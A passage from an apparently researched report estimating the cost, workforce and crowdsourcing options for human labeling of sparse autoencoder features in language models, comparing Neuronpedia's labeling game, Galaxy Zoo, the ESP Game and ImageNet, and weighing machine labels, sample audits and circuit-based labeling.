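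### Training, management and rejected work

A project pays for more hours than go into usable labels. No published study appears to measure this overhead for feature labeling, so the estimate below combines two sourced figures with two assumptions. Each entry is a multiplier on the hours.

| Extra hours | Basis | One-year project | Seven-week project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected work | 440 people recruited for 377 who passed the quality checks | 1.17 | 1.17 |
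| Waiting for tasks | 3 hours a week on top of 29 paid hours | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Training | 40 hours per full-time person (assumed) | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Supervision | One supervisor for 15 labelers (assumed) | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| All four multiplied | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The figure for rejected work comes from Colin and colleagues, who excluded people who failed practice trials or attention checks or took unusually long. The waiting time comes from a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in which two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for a task, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. A labeling project with millions of features ready to assign could avoid most of this waiting.

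Forty hours of training may be too little. In the same survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose employer set an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A strict time limit per feature may therefore lose some of the money it saves to rejected labels. Turnover would also add training hours, since the median worker had been with their employer for only a year.

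At $15 an hour and with an overhead factor of 1.4, tested labels for 12 million features would cost $126 million, or $10.50 per feature. This excludes payroll taxes, software, computing, and the fee of any company that supplies the workers.

### Which input changes the total most

The next table starts from the middle tested case, 6 million hours before overhead, and changes one input at a time.

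| Input | Range | Hours | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive features | 12 million to 1 billion | 6 million to 500 million | 83 |
| Minutes per label, any depth | 1 to 60 | 0.6 million to 36 million | 60 |
| Minutes per label, tested only | 5 to 30 | 3 million to 18 million | 6 |
| Dictionaries per year | 1 to 7.4 | 6 million to 45 million | 7.4 |
| People per feature | 2 to 5 | 4 million to 10 million | 2.5 |

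The number of features has the widest range, but only because the range includes the billion-feature dictionary, which nobody has published. Switching between the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries changes the total by just 25%. For a dictionary that already exists, the time per label affects the total most, and it depends mainly on what the label is meant to establish. Going from quick to functional labels multiplies the middle estimate by ten.

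The time per label is the input with the weakest evidence, so a pilot study should measure it first. A hundred people each labeling features for one day would produce about 4,800 tested labels, enough to estimate the average time per label far better than any published study does.

Errors in the inputs multiply, so if time, redundancy and overhead were each 50% higher than planned, the project would cost 3.4 times its budget.

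### Infeasible or only expensive

Researchers who automate labeling often start by claiming that people can't label every feature by hand. The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 blog post, calls the number of features "an intractable problem of scale to human labelers". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, write that millions of features make it "infeasible for humans to manually interpret each one".

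Labeling a whole dictionary by hand is impractical for a research group that relies on its own staff. In EleutherAI's comparison of human and machine labels, one researcher labeled 35 features while the models labeled 350. One person working full time at two minutes per label could write 60,000 quick labels a year, so 12 million would take 200 years.

Machine labels are also far cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $200 per million features, so 12 million would cost $2,400. Quick labels from one person at two minutes each would cost $6 million, or 2,500 times as much. Checking the machine labels with fuzzing scores from an open model would add about $81,000 at Paulo and colleagues' prices. EleutherAI found that the models' labels were similar to the human ones, so it had little reason to pay that much more, but someone who wants human labels as an independent check on the models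 has a better reason.

Researchers in this field also sometimes call a task impossible when they mean they can't afford it. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote that a full check by crowd workers, at about $600 per label, made large comparisons of labeling methods impossible. Checking the 1,000 labels in their study that way would have cost $600,000. A company could easily pay that, and the researchers got an approximate answer for $720 by sampling.

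With enough money, people could clearly label every feature in a small dictionary. One person could write quick labels for all 16,384 features in the dictionary Kim and colleagues studied in about 14 weeks. EleutherAI priced machine labels for 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 to $8,500. People could write quick labels for the same features in 25 person-years, at a cost of $750,000.

For larger dictionaries, the hours have to be compared with the available workforce. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that about 200,000 people in the US earned money from annotation in 2024. Its survey of 914 annotators implies an average of about 19 hours a week. If all 200,000 worked that much throughout the year, they would supply roughly 200 million hours. This is probably too high, because many people do such work for only part of the year. The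 survey also covered only one platform, owned by the annotation company Scale AI, and the headcount relies on Scale AI's data.

The table compares each case with those 200 million hours, using an overhead of 1.4 and a deadline of one year.

| Case | Paid hours | Share of US annotation hours | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million, quick, three people | 1.7 million | 1% | No, only expensive |
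| 12 million, tested | 8.4 million | 4% | No, only expensive |
| 15 million, tested | 10.5 million | 5% | No, only expensive |
| 12 million, functional | 17 million | 8% | Probably not, but very expensive |
| 1 billion, quick, unchecked | 23 million | 12% | No, but many labels would be wrong |
| 60 layers, tested | 504 million | 250% | Yes |
| 1 billion, tested, low time | 350 million | 175% | Yes |
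| 1 billion, tested | 700 million | 350% | Yes |
| 1 billion, functional | 1.4 billion | 700% | Yes |

Producing 12 million tested labels would cost $126 million, about 0.1% of the $109 billion that Oxford Economics gives for US private investment in AI in 2024. A large AI company could pay that. By the same arithmetic, a project that hired a tenth of the US annotation hours could produce tested labels for about 29 million features in a year, more than the number of live features in either of the two largest dictionaries from 2024.

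The labor needed for functional labels is harder to estimate because no one has timed people writing them. There are probably enough educated workers, since about four in ten of the surveyed annotators had a master's or doctoral degree. But someone would have to teach thousands of them to interpret experiments on a language model, and few people have that skill.

The seven-week deadline makes even the 12-million-feature cases doubtful. With an overhead of 1.6, tested labels would require about 34,000 full-time people. But most annotators work part time. The average annotator works 133 hours in seven weeks, and 40 hours of training would take up nearly a third of that. The project would then need about 89,000 people, or 44% of the US annotation workforce, all recruited at once. A permanent staff could avoid repeating the recruitment and most of the training, but keeping up with seven or eight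 new models a year would still take about 62 million paid hours and cost $0.9 billion annually.

Tested labels for a billion features would cost about $10.5 billion in wages. Oxford Economics estimates that the annotation industry took in between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion worldwide in 2024. The project would therefore need most of the world's annotators for a year, or a new workforce of similar size. Spreading the work over ten years would reduce the staff to 35,000 full-time people, but the model would probably be retired long before they finished.

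## What Neuronpedia and other crowds can supply

Volunteers would remove most of the wage bill, but labeling 12 million features would still take 1.2 million hours if the labels are quick and checked, or 6 million if they are tested. Neuronpedia is the obvious place to look for volunteers. It began as a game in which anyone could label parts of a language model, though researchers now use it mainly as a reference site.

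### The labeling game

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 to document the neurons of GPT-2 small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) describes crowdsourced labels as one of the site's early experiments. He hoped to use them to train models to explain neurons accurately.

Players saw one neuron at a time, along with the texts that activated it most strongly. They voted for an existing label or wrote their own, and a language model then scored the new label using OpenAI's method. In a second mode, players checked labels others had written. They earned a currency called Bones, which they could spend on hats for their characters and pets, and a leaderboard ranked them.

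By the end of the beta test, players had written more than 3,000 labels, cast more than 500 votes and verified more than 2,000 labels. They eventually wrote more than 10,000 labels, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This is weaker evidence of human skill than it sounds, because players could read GPT-4's labels and improve on them, and because the scoring often ignored the words around a token.

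Lin reported a higher count on his Manifund fundraising page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. His last update before the game closed lists about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 verifications. He did not break down the 20,000, so it may include labels that GPT-4 wrote. No one appears to have checked either count independently.

Neither count gives the number of features that players labeled. The game began with the roughly 3,000 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small, and most of the labels probably describe neurons. Researchers later contributed about 3,000 alive features from early sparse autoencoders. Several labels may describe the same neuron, because the site rejected exact duplicates but accepted near ones, such as "banana" and "bananas".

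The project's code repository dates from June 21, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Lin closed the game in early 2024, so it lasted about seven months. If players wrote 10,000 labels in that time, labeling 12 million features at the same rate would take 700 years, or 350 years if they wrote all 20,000. Both figures assume one label per feature and no checking.

The players' labels took little work. At two minutes each, 10,000 quick labels take about 330 hours, or just over eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Players also spent time on votes, checks and skipped neurons. Lin probably spent longer than the players did. In early 2024 he was working more than 70 hours a week on the site, and seven months at that pace would be about 2,100 hours.

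Each automated score cost about $0.24, which Lin at first paid with his own money. He therefore limited players to 3 new labels a day and later raised the limit to 10. Some players wanted to do more, and one offered to continue without scores after reaching the limit. That player also thought there was a realistic chance of forgetting about the site within a few weeks.

The daily limit of 10 labels per player does not by itself explain the low total. Ten thousand labels in seven months is about 47 a day, which five people could have written within the limit. The game had few players who regularly wrote labels.

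Lin closed it because it served only "one facet of a specific research question" and he wanted to help more researchers. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, had persuaded him to change direction after they put about 295,000 of Bloom's features on the site. The grants had also run out by February 2024. None of this shows that players had lost interest, and Lin has not published how many there were or whether their number was growing.

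### What the site holds now

In March 2025, Neuronpedia had data for 11 models, including more than 60 million features and similar items, along with more than 50 million explanations. The 10,000 player labels would be about 0.02% of those explanations. Language models must have written nearly all the rest.

The collection has grown since then. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced more than 64 million features for ten versions of Gemma 3 alone. Adding these to the earlier features gives a total of more than 120 million, if Neuronpedia has kept its earlier data. In October 2026 its home page listed about 40 models and offered a search over 50 million features and other vectors. The search figure is probably lower because it is out of date or leaves out features without labels.

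Neuronpedia doesn't appear to publish a current total of its labels, and any total would include unusable ones. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* lists recent labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They include "browser developer tools" and "garnishes or decorations", but one label is just the letter "M". Another is several hundred words of reasoning about how to phrase the label, although the instructions specified 3 to 20 words.

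It is less clear whether people still write labels there. When Lin uploaded Bloom's features, he said anyone could submit explanations for them. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) still covers users who vote on explanations or add new ones. But in 2026, a feature page shown to signed-out visitors had a machine-generated label, a button to request another from a language model, and no visible field for typing one by hand. Visitors who sign in may have more options.

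Some users evidently prefer to request machine labels. Another Neuronpedia page credits a user with triggering a label that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote. Visitors can also now contribute in other ways. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a tool for generating and uploading attribution graphs. As of October 2026, no post title on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had announced a return of human labeling. A planner should therefore assume that Neuronpedia currently supplies almost no human labels.

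### What a shared platform saves

Neuronpedia would still save a labeling project a lot of engineering. It already displays more features than the largest 2024 dictionaries contain, so 12 million more pages would not be an unusual load. According to Neuronpedia's instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, generating the pages for one dictionary takes an estimated half hour to a few hours. The example dictionary in the instructions has about 32,000 features, so one with millions would need many machines or a longer run. Since 2025, anyone has been able to run a private copy of the site and change its code, for example to add a form for labels.

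Labelers would benefit most from the test field, where they can type a sentence and see whether the feature fires on it. Someone checking the feature for "errors in code" could try the same typo in Python and in ordinary English within a minute. Feature pages also list other features that point in similar directions. A labeler who sees that a feature doesn't fire on the word "state" could look there for a second feature that does.

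These tools can shorten the work on a hard feature, but the planning times of two, ten and twenty minutes already account for them.

The site also makes finished labels easier to reuse. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, almost everything on the site has its own link, so one researcher can send another directly to a feature, a list or a whole dictionary. Visitors can search the labels by meaning, or enter a text and find the features it activates most. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes a public interface that lets other programs read all the data, and full downloads for some dictionaries.

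Sharing labels on a public site prevents two teams from doing the same work. Hundreds of researchers can use each label, and any of them can report a mistake. This makes each hour of labeling more valuable, but the first label for each feature takes just as long to write, and labels still go out of date when someone trains a new dictionary.

Researchers who use the site could label features as they come across them, but there are too few of them to label every feature. If 1,000 of them each gave an hour a week, they would supply 52,000 hours a year and need 115 years to produce tested labels for 12 million features. They would also tend to choose interesting features and leave the rest unlabeled.

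### Three crowds that labeled images

Other projects have recruited far more people for similar work. Galaxy Zoo, the ESP Game and ImageNet are good comparisons because each collected at least a million human answers, and their organizers published most of the figures needed to estimate the labor.

Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007 with photographs of galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Volunteers read a short tutorial and then sorted the galaxies by clicking one of six buttons, such as those for an elliptical galaxy or a clockwise spiral. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) reports more than 40 million classifications by about 100,000 people after roughly nine months. There were nearly 900,000 galaxies, so each received an average of about 44 classifications.

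That much redundancy would be excessive for features, but each click took little time. At an assumed five seconds each, the 40 million clicks took about 56,000 hours, or 28 person-years. The results agreed well with those of professional astronomers on galaxies both groups classified.

The ESP Game collected image labels by pairing two strangers who could not communicate and showing both the same picture. Each typed guesses until they had a word in common, and that word became a label. It then became taboo for that picture, so later pairs had to find a different word.

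Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004), in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, report that 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for 294,000 images in four months. Players worked in pairs, and each pair agreed on 3.9 labels a minute on average. Since each label took two people's time, the total was about 10,900 person-hours.

ImageNet is a collection of pictures sorted by the objects in them that became a standard resource for training image-recognition systems. To build it, Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) used software to search the web for pictures of each object, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the ones that contained it. The number of workers per picture varied because some objects are harder to recognize. In a sample of categories, an average of 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correct.

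The collection eventually held about 14 million pictures in some 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, has said in talks that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Her planning estimate assumed 10,000 candidate pictures per category, three people per picture and half a second per answer. For 22,000 categories, that comes to about 660 million answers and 91,000 hours. Workers may well have been slower, which would make the total higher.

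| Project | Items | People | Duration | Human input per item | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 0.9 million galaxies | 100,000 | 9 months | 44 clicks, 5 seconds each (assumed) | 56,000 |
| ESP Game | 294,000 images | 13,630 | 4 months | 4.3 agreed labels, 31 person-seconds each | 10,900 |
| ImageNet | 220 million candidate pictures, 14 million kept | 49,000 | about 2.5 years | 3 answers, half a second each (planned) | 91,000 |

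### The same crowds on 12 million features

Three answers for each of 12 million features would be 36 million answers, fewer than Galaxy Zoo collected in nine months. This comparison assumes that labeling a feature is no harder than clicking on a galaxy, so the next table also compares hours. The first column of results assumes three answers per feature for Galaxy Zoo and ImageNet, and one agreed label per feature for the ESP Game.

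| Crowd | If a feature took no longer than an item did | Checked quick labels, 1.2 million hours | Tested labels, 6 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 8 months | 16 years | 80 years |
| ESP Game | 3 years | 37 years | 180 years |
| ImageNet | under 2 months | 33 years | 165 years |

The estimates based on hours are much more relevant, but they apply less well to ImageNet than to the other two crowds. ImageNet paid its workers, so with a larger budget it could have bought more hours and finished sooner. The size of the paid workforce is a better guide to what a paid crowd could do. Galaxy Zoo and the ESP Game could grow only by attracting more volunteers or keeping them for longer.

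In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni (2015) measured how much time people gave to seven projects on the volunteer platform Zooniverse. In the first 180 days of each project, about 100,000 people contributed roughly 130,000 hours in total, an average of 1.3 hours each. At that pace, the seven crowds together would need about 23 years to supply 6 million hours.

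The labeling would probably take longer, because the first months are usually the most productive. Most people in the study took part only once, and a small group of regulars did most of the work. Activity tended to decline, with brief recoveries after publicity. A labeling project that based its schedule on its first month would soon fall behind.

### Why features are harder for volunteers

People can judge a galaxy or a photograph at a glance, while a labeler has to read about 20 excerpts to write even a quick label for a feature. A round of the ESP Game lasted two and a half minutes and covered up to 15 pictures. In the same time, a player might finish one feature, with far less sense of progress.

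The material is also less attractive. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers could be the first people to look closely at a particular galaxy, whereas the texts that activate a feature are fragments of web pages, some of them unpleasant. After a player complained about sexual content in the Neuronpedia game, Lin found that nearly every neuron had at least one text that a filter flagged as explicit. He couldn't skip all those neurons, so he let players hide individual texts. A project for school classes would have to filter much more carefully.

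Galaxy Zoo could also give any galaxy to any volunteer. But a labeling game would have to find out which languages and technical subjects each player knows, and it might have few volunteers for the most technical features.

Agreement between volunteers is also harder to use, because software can't simply count votes for free-text labels. Two people who both understand a feature might well describe it in different phrases. The ESP Game avoided this problem by accepting only exact matches, which worked because its players were looking for single words.

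Exact matching would also reward the wrong labels. A label for a picture doesn't have to describe all of it, so "car" is correct for a street scene that also contains a dog. But if two players see 20 excerpts of "don't stop", the quickest word to agree on is "stop", which is too broad. Taboo words would force later pairs to write something else, but they might choose "don't", which is also too broad.

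ImageNet's task is the closest to one part of feature labeling, which is checking whether an excerpt fits a label. Its workers checked whether each picture fitted a name they were given, rather than inventing names themselves.

If three people each checked 90 excerpts per feature, 12 million features would require 3.2 billion answers, about five times as many as ImageNet's plan implies. Reading a 17-token excerpt takes about 3.2 seconds, about six times as long as the plan allowed for a picture. The total would be 2.9 million hours, or 32 times the estimate for ImageNet, not including the time needed to write the labels.

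### The case for a better-funded game

The figure of 700 years is based on what an early version of a game achieved, when one person did all the programming, design and support. Players at first needed an account on GitHub, a site for programmers, which would have put off most of the public. Lin also asked early testers not to share the game widely. The game's known grants came to $27,500, or $2.75 per label, while paying someone $15 an hour to write a quick label in two minutes would cost $0.50. But much of that money and effort went into a platform that outlasted the game.

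A new game would have no financial reason to limit players to 10 labels a day, as the original did. Based on Paulo and colleagues' prices, scoring a label by fuzzing with an open model costs about 0.7 cents, a thirty-fifth of what Lin paid. Scoring 12 million player labels once would cost about $81,000 instead of $2.9 million.

There is also evidence that a good labeling game can keep its players. More than 80% of the ESP Game's players returned on another day, and 33 people each played for more than 50 hours. One visitor to Lin's funding page found the Neuronpedia game engaging enough to ask, half-jokingly, for a subscription. Lin also had some experience reaching the public, since one of his earlier apps had more than a million downloads.

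A very popular game could supply all the hours needed. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could label each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. They pointed out that individual games on popular websites already had that many people playing at once. The same 5,000 players would supply 6 million hours in 50 days, just over the strict seven-week deadline.

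The ESP Game never came close to that in its first four months. Its players put in 10,900 hours, an average of fewer than four people playing at any one time. Each player contributed about 48 minutes on average. At that rate, a feature game would need 1.5 million players for checked quick labels, or 7.5 million for tested ones, and would have to attract that many again for each new dictionary.

Better design could raise both the number of players and the quality of their labels. Lin saw it as a weakness of his game that players never learn the right label for a neuron, whereas word games such as Wordle have a definite solution. A game for pairs could solve this. One player would read a feature's texts and write a label. The other would see only the label and a set of new excerpts, and would pick the excerpts where the feature should fire. Software would already have recorded where it fires,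 so both players could get their score at once.

This arrangement would test each label as well as produce it. If a label was too broad, the second player would answer wrongly and both players would lose points, so the first player would have a reason to be more precise next time. But the designers would have to vary the position of the activating word in the excerpts, because players who want a high score would soon discover the shortcut that Chen found in the fuzzing test.

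A game is cheaper than hiring people only if it attracts enough play. Lin asked donors for $250,000 to run the whole site for a year. At $15 an hour, the same money would pay for about 16,700 hours of labeling, before overhead. If a game with that budget attracted play at the ESP Game's pace of about 33,000 hours a year, it would be cheaper than paid labor, provided the players worked as fast and carefully as employees. If it attracted only as much play as the Neuronpedia game did, hiring people would be far cheaper.

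At the ESP Game's pace, with six minutes per feature for writing and checking, players would finish quick labels for about 330,000 features a year. That is less than 3% of a dictionary with 12 million alive features, but enough for 20 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, the size Kim and colleagues used.

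## Ways to need fewer human labels

A project that can't recruit enough volunteers or pay for enough hours must use fewer human labels. Language models can write labels for people to check. People can also label a random sample, label features only when a question comes up, or write one label for a group of similar features. The calculations here use the middle case for a tested label, in which three people spend ten minutes each. That is half an hour of labor per feature, which costs $7.50 at $15 an hour, before overhead.

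### Machine labels that people check

Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline with three steps. Software first runs the model on ten million tokens of text and records where each feature fires. For each feature, a language model then reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a label. Finally, a language model scores the label with tests such as fuzzing and detection.

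The choice of excerpts affects an automated label much as it would a human's. Labels based on the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Labels based on a range of activations covered more of that activity but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

The choice of text also affects how many features can be labeled. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on the ten million tokens. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a collection closer to the dictionary's training text, only 1% never fired. A project that collects its excerpts from the wrong kind of text would leave out many features it could have labeled.

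EleutherAI put the cost of labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The largest saving comes from scoring, where OpenAI's older test uses about 24,000 input tokens per feature and the newer tests use about 780 to judge five excerpts.

Prices for language models change quickly, but the token counts allow a planner to recalculate the cost. A label takes about 963 tokens of input and 30 of output, so

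$$\text{cost of a million labels} = 963\,p_{\text{in}} + 30\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where the two prices are in dollars per million tokens. In 2024 this came to about $160 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At an assumed $5 for input and $25 for output, 12 million labels would cost about $67,000, less than 0.1% of the $90 million in wages for tested human labels.

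A model that reasons at length before it answers would cost more, about $367,000 for the same 12 million labels if each took 1,000 extra tokens of output. The extra reasoning may not be worth the cost, since EleutherAI found that it made Llama's labels vaguer.

Evidence on how machine labels compare with human ones is limited. EleutherAI's 35 human labels are too few to rule out a moderate difference in quality. EleutherAI also notes that people don't always write labels to maximize an automated score, so a label that people prefer could score lower.

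The remaining labor depends on how many machine labels people reject. Suppose each of 12 million labels is checked by one person for two minutes, for a total of 400,000 hours. If the checkers reject a quarter of the labels, and three people write and test each replacement in the usual half hour of combined work, the replacements take another 1.5 million hours. The total is 1.9 million hours and $28.5 million, about a third of the cost of writing every label by hand. If the checkers reject half, the total rises to 3.4 million hours.

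Automated scores can help decide which labels people should check first. A project could save more by checking only the labels with low scores, but the scores are not reliable enough to exempt the rest. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 excerpts on a four-point scale, and compared the ratings with several automated scores. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and automated scores also have known weaknesses.

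In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used a small version of this arrangement to compare language models. They trained sparse autoencoders with 3,000 features on data about words in context and how well two models predicted them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the features that showed a clear difference between the models, then reviewed its labels in a second round. The researchers rewrote labels that were slightly wrong and dropped features that no label fitted. They could drop features because they wanted only good examples, but a project to label every feature has to record something for each one.

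Some features that fail the check have a clear label that the excerpts don't reveal. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation. Llama 3 found no pattern in the texts, but the words the feature promotes are "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature that makes a model write about reputation. They also found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects. People who relabel a feature after its label is rejected should therefore look at the promoted words before they read more excerpts.

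The project mainly loses independence from language models, which was the reason for wanting human labels. A person who reads a fluent machine label first may also accept it too easily. Checkers can reduce this risk by deciding which excerpts belong together before they see the label, but this slows the check.

### Labels from a feature's direction

A language model can also label a feature without reading any example texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to do this. While the model reads a fixed instruction, software adds the feature's direction to the model's internal activity at one layer. Training on features that already have labels teaches the later layers to produce a label from the direction. The model can then label new features from their directions alone.

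This could save a lot of labor, because the model needs few examples. The table gives results for the 27-billion-parameter model at its best layer. A second language model judged whether each new label agreed with the existing one from Neuronpedia. The last column gives the calculated time people would need to write the training examples as tested labels.

| Training labels | Agreement, ordinary test set | Agreement, clearest features | Human hours |
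|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| 1,500 | 36% | 41% | 750 |
| 12,000 | 48% | 49% | 6,000 |
| 48,000 | 52% | 56% | 24,000 |

People could write all 48,000 examples for $360,000, and the model could then label the rest of the dictionary. The trained model's labels also agreed with about 65% of the existing labels for a smaller dictionary at the same layer, on the same two kinds of test set, without any new examples. A project might therefore reuse its labels this way after retraining a dictionary.

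Agreement of 56% would leave many labels in doubt, though the new method's label may be the better one in some of the disagreements. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model wrote "forever". The token with the strongest activation was always "forever", so the shorter label is better. The results were much worse for smaller models and later layers, and Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their training examples were also machine labels, filtered for quality by a language model, so the method has not yet been tried with human-written labels.

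Natural language autoencoders need no labeled features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the versions tested.

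These systems describe all of the model's activity at a token, while a label describes one feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried giving one of these systems the direction of a single feature instead. It produced passable labels for some features, and some of those labels resembled the machine labels already on Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin call the trial "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works.

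The worst problem is confabulation, in which the text contains false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one system named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighboring tokens. A labeler can't check for recurrence when working from a feature's direction, because the direction doesn't come from a particular place in a text.

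An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a test by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at telling what kind of activation it was. A description can apparently be specific enough to identify an activation without revealing much about it.

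A stronger test, described in the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, started the training from deliberately implausible guesses, such as the claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, the system reconstructed activations almost as well as one that had started from sensible guesses, but more than 99% of its statements were still implausible. For now, a project should treat labels from these systems as suggestions that a person has to test.

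### Auditing a random sample

People can label or check a random sample to find out how good a whole set of labels is. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random labels are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers check 300 labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The audit takes 150 hours and costs $2,250, almost regardless of the dictionary's size. But in a dictionary with 12 million alive features, a 1% error rate still means 120,000 wrong labels, and the audit doesn't show which ones they are.

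A clean sample is also hard to obtain, because the auditors make mistakes. If three auditors each have an error rate of 10%, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of labels, so they would be expected to reject about eight of the 300 labels even if all were correct. A second group would have to review the rejected labels before the project could claim an error rate near 1%, and it should review some of the accepted ones too.

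Sampling works well for a general claim such as "95% of these labels are right", but not for finding rare features. Suppose 100 of the 12 million features are dangerous in some way that a careful labeler would recognize. The table shows what random samples of different sizes would find.

| Features sampled | Hours | Wages | Chance of including any of the 100 | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
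| 300 | 150 | $2,250 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $75,000 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 354,000 | 177,000 | $2.7 million | 95% | 3 |
| 6 million | 3 million | $45 million | nearly 100% | 50 |
| 12 million | 6 million | $90 million | 100% | 100 |

A sample of 10,000 features has a 92% chance of missing all 100 dangerous ones. If the labelers find nothing dangerous in it, the same formula implies only that the dictionary probably has fewer than about 3,600 dangerous features. Finding one dangerous feature takes far less labeling than finding all of them, which requires labeling essentially the whole dictionary.

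People can find many more dangerous features with the same amount of labeling if they can pick likely candidates instead of sampling at random. For example, if a search of machine labels for words like "deceive" and "pathogen" returned 100,000 features, including 80 of the 100 dangerous features, people could label them all for $750,000. A random sample of the same size would contain about one dangerous feature.

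The other 20 dangerous features would be among the remaining 11.9 million, perhaps because their machine labels are wrong. A random sample of 10,000 from the remainder would almost certainly include none of the 20, so the project would have no practical way to tell whether it had missed 20 dangerous features or none.

### Labeling on demand

Researchers could wait until they have a question about a model and then label only the features that bear on it. Most such questions concern particular texts, and only a small part of a dictionary is active on any one text. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active features per token on average.

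Labeling only the active features would still take too much work. Labeling the 300 features active at a single token, and testing those labels, would take 150 hours. A 200-token answer could involve up to 60,000 features and take 30,000 hours, although the real numbers would be lower because many features fire at more than one token. Researchers also need to know which features affect the result they care about.

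They can estimate this without any labels. Let *m* be a number that measures the behavior in question, such as the model's error on a task, and let *a* be a feature's activation. The effect of switching the feature off is the change in *m* when *a* becomes zero, which is approximately

$$m(a=0) - m(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass through the model gives the derivative for every feature. Software can then rank the features and keep those with the largest effects as the circuit for a given behavior.

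*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues, tested how much people could achieve by labeling one circuit. The researchers trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession. The researchers then tested it on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

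The SHIFT method began with a circuit of 67 features. Researchers inspected each by hand, looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output words that change most when it is switched off. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, for example because a feature promoted language associated with women, and switched them off. They then retrained the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

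| Classifier | Predicts profession | Predicts gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Switching off the 55 features removed nearly all the bias, leaving the classifier with 50% accuracy at predicting gender, which is no better than chance. The final classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though the researchers had not used balanced data for the repair.

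They also compared their judgments with a selection made using the balanced data. Switching off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender gave the same accuracy on profession as their own selection, but only 62.9% accuracy for the worst group. They tried the same approach with neurons, but it failed because they could interpret almost none of them.

Inspecting 67 features for two minutes each takes just over two hours, and tested labels from three people would take about 34 hours. The researchers trained three dictionaries of 32,768 features for each of Pythia-70M's six layers, or about 590,000 features in total, and inspected about 0.01% of them. Labeling a 12-million-feature dictionary would take as much labor as about 179,000 investigations of this size with no overlapping features.

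This is the strongest evidence that a useful result can require very few human labels. But the task was unusually convenient because it had two possible answers, a measurable error, and an unwanted signal that people recognize easily.

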